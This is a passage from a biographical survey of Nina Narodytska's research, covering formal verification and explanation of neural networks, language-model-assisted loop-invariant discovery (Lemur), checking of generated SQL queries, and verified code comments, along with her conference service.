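They found two causes in the individual neuron. The first is the size of its encoding. Every weight is +1 or −1, so the encoding has to count every input, and the counter for a neuron with 200 inputs and a threshold of 100 needs about 20,000 auxiliary variables. The second is weak propagation. Suppose x1 is −1 in the example above. If the neuron is known to fire, both other conditions must hold, so x2 is −1 and x3 is +1. But the outputs of neurons deep inside the network are usually unknown, and then x1 = −1 does not determine x2 or x3. The solver has to guess many values before it reaches a contradiction.

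To address this, they changed the training so that weights close to zero become exactly zero and the corresponding inputs drop out of the count. In *Logic-based verification and explanation of NNs*, an undated talk on the project, Narodytska described two additions. One is a standard penalty that pushes more weights towards zero. The other encourages each neuron's sum to stay on one side of its threshold for all permitted inputs, so that its output is constant and the solver doesn't have to work it out.

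The talk gives results for two networks trained on digits with backgrounds:

| Training | Small network: weights, accuracy | Large network: weights, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 200,000, 73.0% | 600,000, 74.0% |
| With zero weights | 26,000, 75.2% | 40,000, 78.2% |
| With zero weights and both additions | 23,000, 76.6% | 34,000, about 80% |

The number of clauses fell from about 3 million to about 50,000, and accuracy did not suffer. The paper reports speed-ups of more than 10 to 20 times, both for finding faulty inputs and for estimating how common they are. The method only helps people who can retrain the network. Narodytska and colleagues called this a strong assumption, but they expected designers to accept it if accuracy held up.

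### Abductive explanations

From 2018 Narodytska also worked with Alexey Ignatiev and João Marques-Silva, then both at the University of Lisbon. Their first joint papers used SAT solvers to learn small decision trees and rule sets, which people can read directly. They then worked on explaining models that cannot be read this way.

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the model's prediction, whatever the other features are. For the input (+1, −1, −1), the example neuron's conditions on x1 and x2 hold and the one on x3 fails. Two conditions are enough for the neuron to fire, so the values of x1 and x2 guarantee the output whatever x3 is. Changing either of them flips the output, so both are needed and the explanation is {x1, x2}.

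In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) showed how to find a set of features whose values guarantee a model's prediction, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. The method works for any model that a solver can represent exactly. It starts with all the features and tests them one by one, using one solver call per feature. Each call checks whether an input with the same values for the other remaining features can get a different prediction. If not, the method drops the feature; otherwise, it keeps it.

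The result is minimal, meaning that no feature can be removed from it, but trying the features in a different order can give a different set. For the input (+1, −1, +1), where all three conditions hold, any two features form an explanation, and the method returns the two it tries to drop last. Finding the explanation with the fewest features is much harder and can take exponentially many solver calls.

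The experiments translated ordinary networks with real-valued weights into linear inequalities and yes/no variables. On 12 small datasets with 9 to 32 features, the networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. A minimal explanation usually took under a second to find and kept 60.5% of the features on average. The smallest explanations kept 52.6%, but on three datasets the program could not find them for all the samples within 30 minutes. For some samples, neither method could remove any features.

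One dataset records how members of the US House of Representatives voted in 16 votes, and the task is to predict each member's party. For one Republican, the explanations for four separately trained neural networks each contained three to five votes. An earlier method's explanation for the same person contained nine, but it was for a Bayesian network, so the difference may be due to the models as much as the methods.

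Explaining images was much harder. For networks that distinguished between two digits, such as 1 and 3, a minimal explanation took 53 seconds on average and kept about 64% of the 784 pixels. The program found no smallest explanation within an hour. When it tried to drop pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledged that this is logically correct but may not help a user much in understanding why the image looks like a 1. Starting with pixels far from the centre gave more natural results, though the guarantee is the same in either order.

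### Explanations and counterexamples

In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) proved a link between this work and the search for harmful changes. In the example, the rule "x1 is +1 and x2 is −1" guarantees that the neuron fires, whatever the values of the other features, and "x2 is +1 and x3 is −1" guarantees that it does not. Any rule of the first kind must contradict any rule of the second on at least one feature (here x2), because otherwise an input could satisfy both and the neuron would have to both fire and not fire. The minimal rules for a prediction are exactly the minimal ways to contradict every rule against it, and vice versa. This relationship generalises the hitting sets used in MaxSAT.

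A version for single inputs followed in 2020, in a paper with Nicholas Asher. For the input (+1, −1, −1), the smallest changes that flip the output are to x1 alone and to x2 alone. An explanation must contain at least one feature from each such change, because otherwise the output could flip while the features in the explanation stayed the same. The only minimal explanation is therefore {x1, x2}. For (+1, −1, +1), changing any two inputs flips the output, but changing only one does not. Each explanation is again a pair, since two pairs chosen from three inputs always overlap.

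This also gives a way to compute the smallest explanation. The procedure guesses a small set of features, and a solver searches for a counterexample that leaves them unchanged. If the solver finds one, the next guess must include at least one of the features the counterexample changed. The 2018 paper already used this procedure, with a MaxSAT solver generating the guesses. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that collecting counterexamples is often faster than computing a smallest explanation directly. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) applies the same duality to changes within a fixed distance of the input. An explanation is then a minimal set of features that, if held fixed, leaves no adversarial example within that distance.

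### Testing heuristic explanations

Widely used explanation tools give no such guarantee. LIME, for example, estimates which features matter by perturbing the input many times and checking the predictions. Anchor looks for a few feature values that almost always preserve the prediction. In "Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting" (2019), Narodytska, Aditya Shrotri, Kuldeep Meel, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proposed a way to measure how often Anchor's explanations are right.

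Suppose a tool explains the output for (+1, −1, −1) by "x1 is +1" alone. Four inputs have x1 = +1, and the neuron fires on three of them, so the explanation is right 75% of the time. Real models have too many inputs to list, so Narodytska and her coauthors encoded the model and the explanation as a formula and used an approximate model counter to estimate how many solutions it has. The counter adds random constraints, each removing about half the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to count. If 50 are left after ten constraints, the estimate is 50 × 2¹⁰, or 51,200. Unlike an estimate from ordinary sampling, this one comes with a proven bound on its likely error.

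A simple count gives equal weight to every combination of feature values, including those that never occur in practice, so an explanation could score badly because of inputs that no user would submit. Similarly, abductive explanations must hold even for impossible inputs, which can make them longer than necessary. Narodytska later worked with Jinqiang Yu and others on extracting background knowledge from data to rule such inputs out.

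### The objection of scale

The main objection to all these methods is that they work only on small networks. Narodytska made this point in the talk and gave rough limits of 200,000 weights for proving robustness to very small changes, 51,000 for approximate counting and 10,000 for compiling a network into a decision diagram or similar structure. The networks in the explanation experiments had at most 20 hidden neurons.

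Later solvers have eased the problem for binarized networks. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard had the solver handle neurons directly as constraints instead of translating them into clauses. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), Yang, Tan and colleagues say this allowed solvers to handle thousands of neurons, while earlier methods could handle only "toy-sized" networks with hundreds.

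Their own solver tracks how many of each neuron's conditions hold and how many are undecided. If the example neuron must fire and x1 is −1, no condition holds yet and two are undecided. Firing requires two, so both must hold. This special-purpose propagator makes the same inference as the counter, but without the auxiliary variables. Narodytska's doctoral research tried to replace propagators of this kind with clauses.

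The solver also writes a proof that a separate, formally verified program checks. Faster verification tools that only approximate a network's behaviour can handle much larger networks, but Yang and colleagues note that these tools have repeatedly given wrong answers in annual competitions. On 125 robustness queries with no counterexample, the new system produced checked proofs for 124, while the best earlier combination of solver and checker produced 77. On 960 counting queries, it certified 827 answers, compared with 41 before. The proof checks also exposed a bug in the solver that ordinary testing had missed.

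These results make exact answers faster to compute and more trustworthy, but only for binarized networks. The test problems date from 2019, and certifying large binarized vision and language models remains a goal.

For other kinds of network, exact solvers can be combined with approximate methods. In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett, Narodytska and colleagues (2022) studied Decima, a neural network that decides which computing job a cluster should run next. They asked whether users could get a job scheduled earlier by exaggerating its size up to 20-fold, much as voters might misreport their preferences. The network has 140 layers when written out in full, with about 11,000 activations for ten jobs.

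Their tool, Vegas, first works forward from the inputs to estimate the range of values each neuron can take. It then works backward from the bad outcome to narrow those ranges, and calls an exact solver only if these steps don't settle the query. With an hour per query, it settled 275 of 298, compared with 233 when it worked only forward. Decima resisted exaggeration in most of these cases but not all. Each proof covers exaggerations by one user in one queue of jobs, so it does not show that the scheduler is safe in general.

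## Language models, program verification and community service, 2022–2026

Broadcom, which makes chips and business software, finished buying VMware in November 2023. This changed the name of Narodytska's employer, but there is no sign that it changed her post. Her speaker biography in *Tutorials and Invited Talks*, from the 2025 Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design (FMCAD), describes her as a staff researcher at "VMware Research by Broadcom". Dutertre and Könighofer give the same affiliation in the September 2026 proceedings, while one of her 2026 papers lists only "Broadcom".

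She continued to publish on explaining neural networks, particularly those that control computer networks. According to her biography at TU Wien Academic Press, which publishes the FMCAD proceedings, she has recently focused on using language models to help verify programs and on using automated reasoning to improve the models' reasoning.

### Proposals and proofs in Lemur

To prove that a program with a loop is correct, a verifier usually needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop and after each pass through it. Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, give an example in which x starts at 0 and y at 100. Each pass adds 3 to x and takes 5 from y, until y is at most 0. The goal is to prove that x ends above y. That statement is false at the start, so it cannot be the invariant, but the equation 5x + 3y = 300 can:

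- It holds at the start, because 5 × 0 + 3 × 100 = 300.
- Each pass preserves it, because 5x rises by 15 and 3y falls by 15.
- It is enough to prove the goal. When the loop ends, y is at most 0, so 5x is at least 300 and x is at least 60.

Checking the equation is routine, but finding it is difficult. Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2023), in *Lemur*, gave the finding to a language model and the checking to a conventional verifier. Haoze Wu, then at Stanford, did most of the work as an intern at VMware Research. Lemur works as follows:

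1. The verifier tries to prove or refute the goal directly.
2. If it can do neither, the language model proposes a statement about the program.
3. The verifier checks whether the goal follows from that statement. If it cannot tell, the model tries to strengthen the statement.
4. If the goal does follow, the statement becomes the new goal, and the process starts again.

Suppose x starts at 0, each pass through a loop adds 4 to it, and the goal is to prove that x never equals 30. In the 2023 edition of SV-COMP, the annual software verification competition, 19 of 24 tools failed on a similar program. If the model proposes that x is even, this is true but doesn't help, because 30 is even too. The stronger statement that x is a multiple of 4 rules out 30, and the verifier can prove it easily because adding 4 to a multiple of 4 gives another multiple of 4.

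A wrong proposal cannot produce a false proof. If the model proposes that x always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, the goal follows, because 30 leaves a remainder of 2. But Lemur must also prove the proposal, and the verifier refutes it at x = 0. Wu and colleagues proved that, if the verifier is sound, Lemur reports success only if the original property holds and failure only if it does not. To guarantee that the procedure stops, they limited the number of proposals per goal and required each new statement to concern an earlier line of the program.

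Lemur can use some false proposals. If a proposed statement stays either true or false throughout each run, Lemur can prove the goal separately for each case.

The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. The models often attached a good invariant to the wrong line, so Wu and colleagues added named markers to the code that the models could refer to. They also prompted the model several times and tried the most frequent proposals first. The table shows how many programs each method verified.

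| Method | 133 programs with one loop | 47 hard SV-COMP programs |
|---|---|---|
| ESBMC, a conventional verifier | 68 | 1 |
| UAutomizer, a conventional verifier | – | 1 |
| Code2Inv, an earlier learned system | 92 | – |
| Lemur with GPT-3.5 | 103 | 14 |
| Lemur with GPT-4 | 107 | 25 |

Wu and colleagues chose the 47 hard programs because neither conventional verifier could solve them within ten minutes, so the two verifiers' low scores in the table reflect the selection. The gain from the language model is still real. Verifiers like UAutomizer typically build candidate invariants from the operators and values in the program text. GPT-4 consistently found the "multiple of 4" invariant, even though the program contains no division or remainder operations.

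The programs were tiny, with fewer than 150 tokens (words and symbols) each. Some needed many proposals, and one took 90. Wu and colleagues reported that the models struggled with multiple loops and complicated formulas, and that verifiers sometimes failed even with a strong invariant. Lemur did not yet help much with complex properties of real C libraries.

### Training small models to find invariants

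Later work raised doubts about whether language models generally improve on purely symbolic verifiers. In *Quokka*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine language models on 866 problems derived from SV-COMP. Pinto and colleagues cite them for the observation that verifiers with language models do not yet have a significant advantage over the best symbolic tools, such as UAutomizer. Wei and colleagues do report that Quokka consistently outperforms earlier verifiers based on language models.

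Narodytska and Wu, who had moved to Amherst College, co-wrote the study by Pinto and colleagues, who looked for a remedy in the training data. Earlier researchers had trained models on the invariants that UAutomizer produces when it proves a program correct. These are valid but often very hard to read. For the loop with x and y, UAutomizer produced a 603-character invariant listing 21 cases, apparently one for each pair of values the loop passes through. A model trained on such examples may learn patterns in the verifier's output rather than the logic of the program.

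Pinto and colleagues first removed redundant parts of the long invariants automatically. A large language model then proposed up to four simpler versions of each invariant, and UAutomizer checked them. They kept a version only if it was a correct invariant and enough to prove the goal. The 21 cases became 5x + 3y = 300, which halved the verification time. This process produced 7,284 examples for training and validation.

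The main test used 123 problems that took UAutomizer more than 15 seconds. Each model proposed one invariant per problem, and the verifier checked in parallel whether the invariant was correct and whether it proved the goal. UAutomizer worked on the original problem at the same time, and the faster result counted. The times below include the model's response time.

| Method | Correct invariants | Problems sped up | Average time |
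|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer alone | – | – | 193 s |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 22.8% | 11.1% | 185.7 s |
| The same model after training | 44.4% | 24.7% | 165.7 s |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 36.3% | 13.6% | 183.6 s |
| The same model after training | 43.4% | 18.4% | 162.9 s |
| GPT-5.2, without special training | 72.4% | 37.1% | 163.4 s |

When Pinto and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3 model on UAutomizer's raw output, the share of its answers that were well formed fell from 99.2% to 81.3%. With the full process, including the clean-up, the share rose to 100%.

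The larger trained model matched GPT-5.2 on total time, but mainly because GPT-5.2 took longer to answer. Excluding the models' response times, GPT-5.2 averaged 155.6 seconds and the trained model 162.1. The scoring also favours combining a model with UAutomizer, because UAutomizer's own time is always available as a fallback. The results therefore show that a small model can cut the average time by about 16% when it runs alongside a symbolic verifier, but not that it could replace one. UAutomizer timed out on 20 of the problems, and no model helped it solve more than four of them in a run.

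Pinto and colleagues note that their training examples come only from programs that UAutomizer can already verify, so the models may inherit its biases. Their models also get no feedback from the verifier after a failed proposal.

Other researchers have given language models more of the work. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) presents a ten-step workflow for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, constructs the proof and revises its invariants or strategy when verification fails. A person reviews what it is trying to prove and gives strategic direction. The doubt about symbolic tools came from 2025 tests on competition programs, which do not establish how well such agents perform.

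### Checking generated database queries

Solvers can also check what language models produce. Text-to-SQL systems translate questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Narodytska worked on one such system, Lucy, with Shay Vargaftik in 2024, according to dblp.

Benchmarks usually count a query generated by these systems as correct if it returns the same results as a human-written reference query on a single test database, but the match may be a coincidence. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for a database on which the two queries give different results.

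Suppose one query selects rows with an id above 1 and the other selects rows with an id above 2. SpotIt starts with a table containing one row of unknown values. It writes a formula for what each query would return and adds the condition that the results differ. A solver then finds an answer, id = 2. If no one-row table makes the results differ, SpotIt tries two rows, and so on up to five. When it finds a database that does, it runs both queries on it to confirm the difference.

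Klopfenstein and colleagues built SpotIt on an existing checker, VeriEQL, which had only limited support for text and dates. They represented a date as a year, a month and a day, with rules for month lengths and leap years. Extensions like this raised the share of query pairs the checker could handle from about 85% to 95%. When SpotIt found a difference, it took less than four seconds on average.

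They tested ten systems on 1,533 questions from BIRD, a widely used benchmark. Measured accuracy fell by 10 to 14 percentage points for every system. The system that ranked first under the usual test dropped from 71.3% to 57.8% and came fourth.

These lower scores measure disagreement with the reference query, which is often wrong itself. To answer one BIRD question, a query must find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The database marks normal results as "-" or "+-", so the reference query should exclude both. But its condition is "not equal to '-', or '+-'", and the database treats the '+-' part as false, so the query excludes only "-".

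Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the cases in which the query from the system that had ranked first differed from the reference query. The generated query was wrong in 26% of them and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the rest, the reference query was wrong. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the usual test but differed from the reference under SpotIt. The reference query was wrong for 31 of these questions, three were ambiguous, and the systems were wrong on only two.

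SpotIt can miss differences that appear only in tables with more than five rows. It also leaves a query's passing grade unchanged if it cannot encode the query or runs out of time. The second limitation matters more on Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark, where SpotIt could handle only 51% to 61% of the query pairs from the two systems tested.

### Verified comments on generated code

Lemur needs someone to state what the program should do. In *VIVERRA* (2026), Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues had the language model do this as well as write the program. The user describes a task in ordinary language. The model lists properties that a correct program should have, writes the program in C, and inserts the properties as assertions, conditions that must be true at particular points in the code. Verifiers then check each assertion. If it passes, Viverra adds it to the program as a comment in plain English.

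Viverra checks a reduced version of the program in which each loop runs at most five times. This limits the number of steps the verifier has to consider, which makes the checks feasible without a loop invariant. If an assertion fails on its own, Viverra tries again, assuming that all earlier assertions hold. A comment based on such a proof lists the unproved assertions it depends on.

Wu and colleagues tested Viverra with GPT-5.1 on 17 tasks, including sorting, Sudoku and tic-tac-toe. The programs contained 514 assertions. The verifiers proved 474 without further assumptions and 5 with them, leaving 35 unproved. Fourteen of the unproved assertions came from a single program, where the verifier had approximated some operations too loosely and reported errors that did not exist. Checking each program took between 2.4 seconds and about 35 minutes.

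Proving an assertion may still reveal little about whether a program is correct. In the paper's sorting example, one assertion is meant to check that a counter equals the number of swaps. But it compares the counter with a variable whose value the previous line copied into the counter, so it would hold even if the program had counted wrongly. Another assertion states that the final array is in order, but a program that replaced every number with zero would also satisfy it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the value of the comments depends on whether the model writes meaningful assertions.

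They also tested whether the comments help people understand code. Crowdworkers with a background in information technology answered ten multiple-choice questions about the programs, and at least 20 people saw each version of each question. Those who saw the verified comments were more accurate on eight questions and equally accurate on the other two. On a question about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%, although people took longer to answer. Wu and colleagues based each question on one of the verified assertions, so the comments were often directly relevant to the answer. The study shows that readers use such comments, but it is weaker evidence that they understand the rest of the program better.

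The main limit is that the guarantees apply only to the reduced program, which the language model produces. An assertion can hold in that version but fail in the program the user receives. The sorting program, for example, must accept up to 100 numbers, far more than five passes of a loop can handle. Lemur's proofs, by contrast, cover every run of the original program.

### Conference service and talks

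Since 2022 Narodytska has helped run several meetings on formal verification, many of them about machine learning. The table draws on dblp and the 2026 proceedings edited by Dutertre and Könighofer. It does not cover any committee work for the main conferences on SAT, constraint programming or general AI.

| Year | Meeting | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FoMLAS, a workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems that use machine learning | Co-editor of the proceedings |
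| 2023 | FoMLAS | Co-editor of the proceedings |
| 2023 | FMCAD Student Forum | Co-author of the forum's report, with Mikoláš Janota |
| 2024 | SAIV, the first International Symposium on AI Verification | One of seven editors of the proceedings |
| 2024 | FMCAD | Co-editor of the proceedings, with Philipp Rümmer |
| 2026 | FMCAD | Member of the programme committee and the student forum committee |

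The 2026 FMCAD conference, which also included her paper on MaxSAT, invited work on verifying AI systems and on using AI in formal methods, for example to find invariants. It received 224 submissions, far more than usual, and accepted 70.

Narodytska presented Lemur at a workshop on mathematical reasoning and AI at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, according to NeurIPS's *Lemur* page. She gave an invited talk on Lemur and related work at FMCAD in 2025. FMCAD also lists her invited talks and tutorials at its 2018 conference, the constraint programming conference CP in 2019 and 2022, the AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI in 2020, and the knowledge representation conference KR in 2024. Others were at LMML in 2022, the summer school ESSAI in 2023 and CapeKR in 2025.

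### Public statements on AI

A web search and a news search found no public statements by Narodytska on AI risk or regulation. The views in the recent papers she co-wrote are about software reliability. In the Viverra paper, Wu and colleagues warn that a few verified properties may mislead users into believing that the whole program is correct. They recommend interfaces that make the scope of each guarantee clear, and training that familiarises future software engineers with partial specifications. They write that verified comments should complement testing and human review, not replace them.
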